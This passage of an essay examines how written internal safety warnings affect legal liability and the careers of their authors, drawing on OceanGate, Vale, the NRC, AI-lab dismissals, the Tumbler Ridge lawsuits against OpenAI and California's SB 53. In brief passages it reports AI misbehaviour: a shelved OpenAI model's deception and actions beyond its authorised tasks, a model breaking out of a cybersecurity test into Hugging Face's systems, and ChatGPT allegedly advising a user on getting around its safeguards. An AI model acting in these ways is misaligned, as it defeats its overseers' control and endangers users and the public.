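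The agency's inspector general checked some of the complaints about ratings in 2010. In several cases, an employee's score had fallen in the period after they filed a non-concurrence, but the inspector general could not show that the objection caused the drop, which would be difficult with numbers this small. If three in ten employees get a lower rating in any given year and ten employees file objections, there is about a 15% chance that five or more of them will get lower ratings even if the objections have no effect.

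Few objectors officially complained of reprisal. The Office of Enforcement found what appeared to be five reports in three years, and suggested that people who suffer reprisal may expect disbelief, inaction or further punishment if they report it. In a 2015 agency-wide survey, about a third of employees thought the formal processes harmed careers, and about half did not know. Around 62% were still willing to use them, and 77% thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC, compared with 45% in 1998. A spokesman said in 2014 that the chief of the risk analysis division had filed an objection that year and still had his job, though a division chief is better placed to object than a junior engineer.

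Lochbaum concluded that the NRC had a "chilled work environment", but the study itself concluded that the data did not establish this or show that reprisal was pervasive. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the NRC defines a chilling effect by what staff perceive, and many staff perceived a risk. There is much less evidence on how many careers suffered. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels at six federal agencies by the watchdog group POGO, similarly reports that many employees feared reprisal or thought the channels were a waste of time, but that some who used them said nobody had retaliated against them.

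NRC managers do not normally risk prison by overruling a colleague's technical objection. If they punished objectors, they probably did it for more ordinary reasons, such as irritation or a wish to finish the document. This weakens the claim that knowledge-based liability causes retaliation, but someone who writes a warning memo may face those ordinary motives as well as an executive's fear of liability. An engineer at an AI company also usually lacks a federal employee's job security.

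### An inspection report at OceanGate

David Lochridge was director of marine operations at OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. In January 2018 he wrote an inspection report that criticised the vessel, which was still being built. His main concern was its carbon-fibre hull, which OceanGate had not scanned for flaws. The company planned to rely on acoustic sensors to detect the hull starting to fail, but he thought they might give only milliseconds of warning. He wrote that managers had dismissed his concerns when he raised them aloud, and that he was now writing them down "so there is an official record in place".

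The chief executive, Stockton Rush, met Lochridge the next day, and OceanGate fired him. Lochridge said it fired him for refusing to accept dives with people aboard until someone had scanned the hull. OceanGate said he had refused to accept its lead engineer's assurances. Lochridge complained to a federal agency, and OceanGate sued him, alleging among other things that he had disclosed confidential information. They settled in late 2018, and he withdrew his complaint.

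In June 2023 *Titan* imploded on a dive to the *Titanic*, killing five people, including Rush. The Coast Guard made Lochridge's report an exhibit in its investigation, and he testified in September 2024. He said it had been "inevitable" that something would happen, according to Michigan Public (2025). The hull he had inspected had cracked and been replaced by OceanGate before the fatal dive, but his complaint about the lack of independent checks also applied to the new hull.

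The Coast Guard's August 2025 report criticized OceanGate's "toxic safety culture" and its "inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection process", as quoted in 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*. It also found that the company had used firings of senior staff, and the threat of more, to discourage people from raising safety concerns. Tony Nissen, the engineering director who had defended the design against Lochridge, testified that Rush fired him too, in 2019, after he refused to approve the hull for a trip to the *Titanic*.

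The Coast Guard said that if Rush had survived, it would have recommended that the Justice Department consider a manslaughter charge against him. Under the relevant statute, someone who operates a vessel can be guilty if deaths result from his negligence, but an executive of the company that owns it must have "knowingly and willfully" caused or allowed the misconduct. Rush was piloting *Titan*, so prosecutors might not have needed Lochridge's report. If he had stayed ashore, the report could have been central to the case.

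Probably no liability rule would have made Rush listen, since he was confident enough in the hull to ride in it himself.

### The email to Vale's chief executive

Someone who wants to avoid Lochridge's fate can send a warning anonymously. On 9 January 2019 Fabio Schvartsman, chief executive of the Brazilian mining company Vale, received an anonymous email warning, among other complaints, that the company's dams were at their limit. Sixteen days later a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near the town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people.

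State prosecutors charged Schvartsman and 15 other people with intentional homicide in January 2020. They alleged that he had responded to the email by demanding to know who sent it, and had called the author a "cancer". Brazilian law treats someone who accepts the risk of causing a death as having intended it, so what Schvartsman knew was very important to the case. A search for the author suggests that he had read the email, but not that he believed it, since an executive who thought it malicious might have been just as eager to identify the author.

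Schvartsman denied wrongdoing. After the case moved to the federal courts, an appeals court dismissed the charges against him in March 2024 for lack of evidence, and prosecutors appealed. The case against other defendants continued, with hearings scheduled into 2027.

Anonymity made the email less useful both as a warning and as evidence. A general statement about Vale's dams did not identify the one that was about to fail, and Schvartsman could not simply call the author and ask. Prosecutors also could not easily put the author on the witness stand to explain how they knew. Anonymity may also be difficult to keep, because the more specific a warning is, the fewer people could have written it. If only five engineers have seen the results of a failed test, an unsigned memo that quotes them probably came from one of those five.

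### Dismissals at AI developers

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had written a memo in 2023 calling the company's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". He said he first shared it with colleagues and some of the leadership. After what he called a major security incident, he also sent it to members of the board, and he said human resources formally warned him for doing so. According to Aschenbrenner, when OpenAI fired him in April 2024, it told him the memo was a major reason for dismissing him instead of warning him again.

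OpenAI said it had dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a document about future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that it appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

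Aschenbrenner's case is the closest of the AI cases to an escalation memo, because he took a specific written warning past his managers to people who could overrule them. If his account is accurate, OpenAI gave him his first formal warning for doing so, but his is the only detailed account of what the company told him.

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2024 and was soon promoted to a leadership role. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he says he complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety in its chatbot, Grok, "virtually guaranteed" that the company would break the law. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* mentions discriminatory bias among the risks he says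 he raised.

Kim alleges that Musk wanted proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, resisted it. Kim says Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on safety. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

The alleged timing fits the theory of exclusion better than a dismissal after a memo would, because a dismissal at that point would have stopped leaders from hearing a warning. But if Kim is right about Musk, Ba was keeping information from a chief executive who had asked for testing, perhaps to protect his own schedule or authority, rather than shielding one who preferred not to know. Timing is also weak evidence by itself, because someone who regularly briefs leaders on safety will often have a presentation coming up when he is fired.

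On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had been posting about the dangers of AI. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, and Korbak had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so.

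OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of sharing confidential company information. The *Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The three told NPR that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

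Both sides could be partly right, since a company can find a real breach of its rules and punish it more severely because the person responsible is a nuisance. The best test would be to compare how OpenAI treated other employees who mishandled similar information without criticising the company in public, but only OpenAI has those records. The public accusations also concern posts and outside contacts, so the case is poor evidence about what happens to someone who sends a memo to their superiors and shows it to nobody else.

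| Author | Author's account | Company's account | Finding by a court or agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lochridge | Fired for objecting to an unscanned hull | He refused the lead engineer's assurances | The Coast Guard found that OceanGate used dismissals to discourage safety concerns |
| Aschenbrenner | His security memo was a major reason | He leaked information, and his concerns played no part | None known |
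| Kim | Fired for safety complaints | No immediate response | None known |
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni | Punished for speaking out | They mishandled sensitive information | None known |

In both OpenAI cases, the company objected to information going to outsiders. Staff who can't get a fair hearing at work have a reason to ask outside experts whether they are right, but doing so gives the company a separate ground for dismissing them. An engineer who wants any dispute to be only about his memo should keep the memo inside the company.

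The anonymous cases that AIWI has collected add less than you might expect from their number. AIWI summarised 16 disclosures from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI between March 2025 and February 2026, relying on public reports and not contacting any of the companies. Six concerned OpenAI and five xAI. According to one summary, xAI's safety team raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material and nobody acted on them. AIWI also says that OpenAI built a tool that used internal messages and email to work out which employees had access to leaked information.

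AIWI, which helps whistleblowers, chose these cases from more than 70 it had found. The information in them had already reached journalists or regulators, so they would not include a memo that a company handled well. The sources are anonymous, so nobody can follow their careers. AIWI's six named cases are more informative about careers, and their outcomes vary. Shane Jones, who complained about violent images from a Microsoft image generator, still works at Microsoft, and others have founded organisations.

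People with scarce technical skills can often recover from a dismissal. Aschenbrenner started an investment firm, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made Kim its president. Losing a job may therefore frighten an AI researcher less than it frightened Lochridge. But safety inside the company suffers just as much, because the person who knew about the danger is no longer there to argue about it.

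### Why exclusion is harder to prove than dismissal

All the authors in the table left on a known date after somebody's decision. An engineer whose manager just stops inviting him to meetings has much less evidence. The NRC study lists four things an employee must show to support a complaint of discrimination: that he raised a concern, that he suffered an adverse action, that the people responsible for the action knew about his concern, and that the concern was at least part of their reason for it.

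A written warning helps with the first and third, since the email that gives an executive notice of a danger also proves that she knew who had complained about it. If the company fires the employee who sent it, the second is easy to prove too. If it leaves him out of a launch review, he has to find out that the review took place and show that being left out harmed him. The company can reply that it wanted a smaller meeting. Each such decision may have a reasonable explanation, and the pattern may become clear only after a year, when he may have stopped trying to attend.

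Exclusion is even harder to challenge when it happens before anyone writes a warning. If an executive keeps an engineer off the safety team because she expects him to send memos, he has not yet raised a concern she could be retaliating for. This kind of exclusion protects her best, and neither the surveys nor the cases above can measure it.

By contrast, firing someone who has already written a memo does not remove the notice he gave, and it may even strengthen the evidence. If the chief executive in the drug-checking example claims she never opened the engineer's email, a prosecutor can ask why she fired him two days later. The dismissal does not prove that she believed him, since she may have thought him incompetent or insubordinate. But it makes it difficult for her to claim that his warning got lost among hundreds of others.

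Firing an employee who wrote a warning also makes him a more willing witness. An employee who hopes for a promotion may play down a disagreement, but one who has lost his job has less reason to. If he sues, his lawyers can use discovery to get the messages about his dismissal, possibly years before the product has hurt anyone. Kim's complaint has already put his alleged warnings about Grok into a public court file. If Grok later causes the kind of harm he described, the victims' lawyers will be able to identify him as a witness from that file. A settlement might keep him from talking to reporters, but it could not stop a court from ordering him to testify.

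An executive who thought only about her liability would therefore rarely fire an author to deal with a memo he had already sent, but she might do it to prevent the next one. In the $50 million example, each true warning about a 2% danger costs her $150,000. If one dismissal persuades ten colleagues not to send such warnings, it saves her $1.5 million, which may be more than the employment suit costs her. The Coast Guard's finding that OceanGate used dismissals to discourage others is evidence that this can work, although Rush may have been thinking about his schedule rather than his liability.

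### Authors who stay on the project

A company may also leave an employee responsible for the problem he warned about, without punishing him for the warning. Timothy Brown, who ran security at the software company SolarWinds, said in a 2018 presentation that its defences left critical assets in "a very vulnerable state". Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence later hid malicious code in the company's software, which thousands of customers installed. SolarWinds discovered the attack in December 2020.

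In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and Brown for fraud, citing his own presentations as evidence against him. The SEC alleged that a statement on the company's website had described its security as much better than it was, and that Brown had helped circulate the statement while knowing about the weaknesses he had reported to his colleagues.

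In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claim about the website statement to proceed against both defendants. The SEC dropped what remained in November 2025 and cannot sue again over the same claims. No court found that Brown had done anything wrong, but he was a defendant for two years.

The SEC sued Brown because, it alleged, he had said one thing inside the company while endorsing something different in public, not because he had written warnings. AI safety staff could easily be in the same position, because many of them help to write the reports that developers publish with new models. If an engineer emails the chief executive that a model approves fatal doses, and then puts his name on a public report saying that tests found no serious problems, the email is evidence against both of them.

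People who put warnings in writing can themselves face criminal charges. Makoto Namba, an engineer at the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, worked on the safety certificate for the Brumadinho dam. In May 2018 he emailed colleagues that the dam seemed likely to fail the stability test, that strictly they could not sign the declaration, and that Vale would press them to sign anyway. TÜV SÜD certified the dam as stable, and prosecutors later charged Namba and Schvartsman with homicide. The email is evidence that Namba was honest about the problem in May, but it also counts against him for anything he approved afterwards, because it shows he already knew.

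A jury may still sympathise with a junior employee whose own messages are used against him. Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot who dealt with regulators about the 737 MAX, messaged a colleague in 2016 that a flight-control system was behaving wildly in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Two of the planes later crashed after that system malfunctioned, killing 346 people. Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud, alleging that he had misled regulators, and his messages were among their main evidence. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about a change to the system and that he was a scapegoat. The jury acquitted him in March 2022. He had not sent his concerns to anyone who could have stopped the plane, so his messages gave him few of the benefits of a written warning, but prosecutors could still use them against him.

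An engineer who writes a warning and stays at the company can refuse to sign the approval and keep his name off public statements he thinks are false. If his manager says the problem is fixed, he can ask for the new test results in writing before he changes his position. But by refusing to sign, he also gives up his vote on the launch, which suits an executive who wants to exclude him.

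## How two internal warnings fared at OpenAI

The outcomes of two internal warnings at OpenAI are public. According to several lawsuits, safety staff recommended telling the police about a ChatGPT user in June 2025, and the company's leaders refused. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model that had done badly in the company's own safety tests.

### An account flagged eight months before a shooting

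On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

According to one complaint described in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's automated systems had flagged Van Rootselaar's account the previous June for "gun violence activity and planning". The company's investigators read the conversations. They allegedly concluded that she posed "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

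The recommendation became public through the press, not through discovery, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported after the shooting that staff had debated calling the police. British Columbia's own lawsuit relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the newspaper, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). It is not publicly known whether the investigators made their recommendation in an email, a case file or a meeting, so it may not have been a written warning in the full sense.

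### What the recommendation adds to each claim

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was badly injured at the school, first sued OpenAI in British Columbia. They alleged that the company had "specific knowledge" of the shooter's "long-range planning", according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. In April 2026 seven families, including Gebala's, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco, alleging negligence, a defective product, and aiding and abetting the shooting.

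The recommendation matters least to the product claim, in which the families say that GPT-4o, the model Van Rootselaar used, reinforced violent thoughts instead of challenging them. A product can be defective whether or not anyone flagged a particular user. In the negligence claim, the recommendation helps show that the company could have foreseen violence. It matters most to the aiding and abetting claim, because California generally requires proof that the defendant actually knew of the specific wrong and gave substantial help or encouragement. If software alone had seen the conversations, the families would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI knew what she was planning.

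The order of events still makes that claim hard to prove. The families need to show that the defendant knew and helped at the same time. Any help ChatGPT gave her before her account was flagged came before the investigators knew about her, and any help after the ban came through an account that OpenAI says it did not know about. Failing to stop someone does not usually count as help unless the law already required the defendant to act.

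Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September. They alleged that OpenAI had made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to Claims Journal (2026). That wording resembles California's test for punitive damages.

The September complaints also alleged for the first time that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, as Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. It does so "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove. If discovery confirmed this, jurors would hear that OpenAI had weighed a shooting against its reputation, which could hurt the company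 as much as Blankenship's remark about paying the fines hurt him. It would also help the plaintiffs connect the decision to an officer or managing agent, as California requires for punitive damages against a company.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and denied that public relations had played any part. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. That makes him an obvious person for the plaintiffs' lawyers to question. It also raises the possibility that lawyers took part in the decision, in which case OpenAI may claim privilege over some of the messages. Privilege would probably cover a question to a lawyer about whether the company had to call the police, but probably not an investigator's assessment of how dangerous the user was.

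British Columbia sued on 21 September. It wants OpenAI to help pay for a replacement school, mental health care and other costs, and it wants a court to order changes in how the company handles such conversations. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argued in a filing quoted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). To prove that, the province will need evidence of what the police would have done with the information in June 2025 and whether their response would have stopped an attack the following February.

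### Credible, but was it imminent?

OpenAI says the account did not meet its criteria for telling the police. In April 2026 it described its policy as notifying them when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The investigators' alleged conclusion includes the word "credible" but not "imminent". An attack eight months away is hard to call imminent, and the Gebala family's own phrase, "long-range planning", supports OpenAI on this point.

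The investigators and the leaders may therefore have disagreed about the rule even though they agreed about the danger. An employee in that position should say in the warning whether the case meets the company's threshold and, if it doesn't, why the company should act anyway. Otherwise an executive can later say that she read the warning, believed it and followed the policy.

A policy written in advance is a good defence against a claim of recklessness, because it suggests that the executive was applying a standard rather than ignoring a danger. But a rule that covers only imminent violence excludes the cases in which the police would have the most time to intervene. A jury could decide that the policy itself was unreasonable, especially if staff had warned leaders that it was.

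In April, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police to the account. He did not rely on the policy. British Columbia alleges that he promised reforms in the letter and never followed through.

### Whether OpenAI had to warn anyone

OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to contact the police. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that the full text of the motion became public on 7 December 2026, several weeks after OpenAI filed it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies in the motion that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

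American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The psychotherapist's duty is an exception, and it comes from a case that also involved an internal warning. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the plaintiffs alleged that a university psychologist had written to the campus police asking for help confining a patient who intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Officers briefly detained the man, then released him. The psychologist's superior then allegedly asked for the letter back, ordered staff to destroy all copies, and told them to take no further action. The patient killed Tarasoff about two months after revealing his plan. The California Supreme Court held that therapists can have a duty to take reasonable steps to protect a patient's intended victim.

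If OpenAI had no legal duty to call the police, the investigators' recommendation does little to support the claims over its failure to do so. Knowing about a danger does not make someone liable for doing nothing unless the law required them to act. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI took on a duty when it set up a team to look for threats. That argument might win the case, but it would also give other companies a reason not to have such a team.

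The recommendation has already made OpenAI's defence harder. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a private lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. OpenAI would find it difficult to say that about Van Rootselaar, whose conversations its investigators had read. The comparison supports Casper's view of how a warning affects a company's legal position. It also supports his critics, because a company that had nobody read the flagged conversations could still say it did not know.

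OpenAI instead defends the chatbot's responses, saying that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. After a series of these responses, she wrote that she disliked the new version and would use another company's model, and OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had also advised her on how to get around its safeguards. Both accounts could be true of a user who sent thousands of messages. The refusals are evidence about the product's design, but they don't show what any executive knew, since software can refuse a request without anyone at the company being alerted.

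Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on OpenAI's duty by early December. On 3 December she rejected the company's request to keep all the conversations secret, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, but Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy.

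She also has to decide whether the cases belong in California. OpenAI wants them heard in British Columbia because the police, medical and school witnesses are there and a California court can't compel them to testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It argued in one motion that local courts and jurors are "best suited" to assess the issues (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that the decision not to report the account was made in the United States.

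The witnesses in Canada mostly know about causation, while those in California know what OpenAI's leaders heard and why they did nothing. Moving the case to Canada would make the recommendation less dangerous to the company, because in British Columbia a party can usually question only one representative of an opposing company before trial, and Canadian courts award punitive damages more sparingly. An executive deciding whether to override a warning might therefore worry less about harm that is likely to happen abroad.

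### Florida's subpoena and lawsuit

Florida's criminal investigation concerns the university shooting, in which the gunman killed two people and wounded six. The state Attorney General's office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. It wanted every version in force between March 2024 and April 2026, with the dates of any changes. It also asked for OpenAI's public statements about the attack and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting.

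The subpoena did not ask for internal emails or safety warnings. Policies show what OpenAI told its staff to do, but not what any executive knew about this gunman. They could still lead prosecutors to evidence of what executives knew. If OpenAI changed its reporting rule, for example, prosecutors could ask who wanted the change and what they wrote. The subpoena also covers June 2025, so the records should contain the rule that applied to Van Rootselaar's account.

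OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters said ChatGPT had given the gunman factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal (Schneider, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, 2026).

The state's civil lawsuit, filed in June, puts more emphasis on internal dissent. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company and Altman of "suppressing internal safety warnings" and of disregarding experts inside and outside the company while assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The announcement does not identify the warnings or who wrote them. OpenAI has denied the state's claims.

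As in New Mexico's case against Meta, Florida could try to win by comparing what OpenAI's staff told its leaders with what the company told the public. It may not have to prove that anyone knew the public statements were misleading. Under the state's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices, even a "willful" violation can be one that the company should have known about.

### Why nobody made the telephone call

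Calling the police is much less of a burden on a company than delaying a product, so the recommendation should have been easy to accept. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR he was unsurprised that it failed, and blamed "incompetence and greed". He was judging the company's behavior during and after his time there, not describing the June 2025 discussion. There is also a less damning explanation.

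Suppose each report to the police costs a company $10,000 in staff time and lost trust among users who expect privacy. As in the earlier examples, an executive risks $50 million, and a recommendation on file raises her chance of liability after an attack from 5% to 40%. Reporting a user is worthwhile for her if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 250 without the recommendation, or 1 in 2,000 with it. But if she thinks the law doesn't require reporting, she might put her chance of liability at only 0.5% even with the recommendation on file. She would then report only users whose chance of attacking someone was above 1 in 25.

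OpenAI's leaders may have thought Van Rootselaar was less dangerous than that, or they may not have thought about liability at all. Either way, the staff had little legal leverage in June 2025, because no court had held that a chatbot company must report its users. If Corley finds such a duty, staff who make the same recommendation in the future would have far more leverage.

A written warning might even have too much leverage. Suppose investigators recommend reporting 1,000 users, each of whom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking someone. An executive who faces a 40% chance of liability would report all of them, and the police would hear about roughly 999 people who were never going to hurt anyone. That could be justified if it prevented a school shooting, but she would decide without weighing the harm to those users or the burden on the police. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara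 University, told NPR that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them.

### The model OpenAI held back

A week after British Columbia sued, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

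There is no public record of an escalation memo about GPT-6.1 Astra, or of any employee having to fight for the delay. The warning may have been just a set of poor test results that the testers passed to leaders who took them seriously. That would be a success for OpenAI's safety process, but it would be weak evidence of how much leverage dissenting staff have, because nobody would have dissented.

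OpenAI's public explanation is that the model did not meet the company's standards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI later said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Leaders could also have had commercial reasons. Customers who let a model work unsupervised would soon notice if it lied to them or did things they had not authorised, so OpenAI could have lost business over a bad release even without a lawsuit.

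Fear of liability may also have played a part. By late September OpenAI faced dozens of lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, many of which accused its leaders of overruling safety staff. An executive who had read those complaints that summer might have been reluctant to risk the same accusation again. If so, the 2025 recommendation to call the police, which was not followed at the time, helped to stop a release more than a year later. But there is no public evidence of this, and the timing proves little, because people were suing OpenAI so often that almost any decision would have followed a new lawsuit.

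OpenAI says it followed a standard in both cases: the account fell below the threshold for a report, and the model fell below the threshold for a release. If so, staff may have more influence when they help write the standard than when they object to a particular decision. A warning that cites a standard is also stronger, because an executive who releases a model that failed her own company's test can hardly say she considered the result unimportant.

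### Which documents would settle the question

OpenAI's leaders may have held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the results convinced them (an information effect) or because they did not want a record of having ignored the results (an evidence effect). The public statements fit both explanations, but internal documents could distinguish between them.

| Document | Signs of an information effect | Signs of an evidence effect |
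|---|---|---|
| Launch schedule | Leaders dropped the October date soon after hearing the results | They kept the date until someone put the results in writing |
| Leaders' messages about the risk | Their estimates of the danger rose | Their estimates stayed the same, but they changed the decision |
| Later instructions to the testing team | Fix the model and repeat the tests | Soften the wording or send the results to fewer people |
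| Decisions about similar warnings given only aloud | Leaders usually acted on those too | They usually overrode them |

The first row would be the most informative, because a spoken briefing and a written report can contain the same results. If a leader changed her decision only after the written report, the record it created was probably the reason. She might still say that she hadn't properly understood the results until she saw them on paper.

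For Tumbler Ridge, the most useful documents would be the investigators' case file, the reply they received, and OpenAI's decisions about other users the investigators wanted to report. Suppose leaders accepted 30% of such recommendations before the April lawsuits and 80% afterwards, although the cases were no more serious. That would suggest that something other than the danger had changed their minds. The lawsuits could have done so, but so could horror at the shooting or a wish to avoid more bad publicity. Telling which would require messages from the people who made the decisions.

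The plaintiffs may get some of these records if their cases go forward. The records about GPT-6.1 Astra are less likely to come out, because OpenAI did not release the model and so it caused no harm that anyone could sue over. The evidence effect would also be harder to find in either set of records, because leaders who were worried about being punished would probably talk to their lawyers, while leaders who believed a model was dangerous would probably discuss it with engineers, in messages that a court could order the company to hand over.

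## Can reporting laws carry a warning to the top and protect its author?

An executive can arrange not to hear warnings only if she controls how they reach her. Legislators can take away some of that control by requiring companies to open a reporting channel, pass staff reports to the people in charge, and not punish the staff who wrote them. California tried this in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53.

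### Whose warnings California protects

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before have to run a reporting channel. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, though others have probably met them since.

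An employee who warns of danger is protected only if they are a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm that follows the theft of a model's weights and deaths caused by a model that has escaped control. The Institute notes that a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks. Under either reading, an executive who moves a likely author to unrelated research may also remove that employee's protection, because the employee is no longer responsible for those risks.

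The author must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger results from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading control, or by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

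The engineer's email about opioid doses would not qualify. Twelve deaths are too few, and even a thousand might not qualify, because the patients died in separate incidents and approving a bad prescription is not on the list.

Some real cases also fall outside the definition or close to its limits. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this would have been warning about behaviour the definition covers, but would also have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The paper also describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety.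 OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, child safety is not among the dangers SB 53 lists.

SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. An early draft covered them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, but set the threshold at 100 casualties instead of the final law's 50. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

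Employees outside the safety team can also use California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government or to a manager. SB 53 added to the violations they can report by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and by forbidding them to make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. An accountant who discovers that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework can therefore report this without showing that anyone was in danger.

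### The trouble with protecting only reports of broken promises

Whether an employee can report a violation of the company's safety framework depends on what the framework promises. Suppose one developer's framework rules out releasing any model that fails a test of whether it can help with biological weapons, while another's promises only to consider the results. If both release models that failed the test, an employee of the first developer can report a violation, but an employee of the second may have none to report.

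Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, speaking for themselves rather than the Institute, warned about this problem while California was still deciding what to do. A draft report by a working group Newsom had appointed seemed to suggest that the law should protect warnings about lawful but risky conduct only if the conduct broke company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, replied that such a rule would "perversely discourage companies from adopting strong internal policies". Stricter policies would give employees more to report, so companies would adopt weaker ones and might take more risks. They wanted protection to depend on how serious and likely the danger was, as it does in several existing laws.

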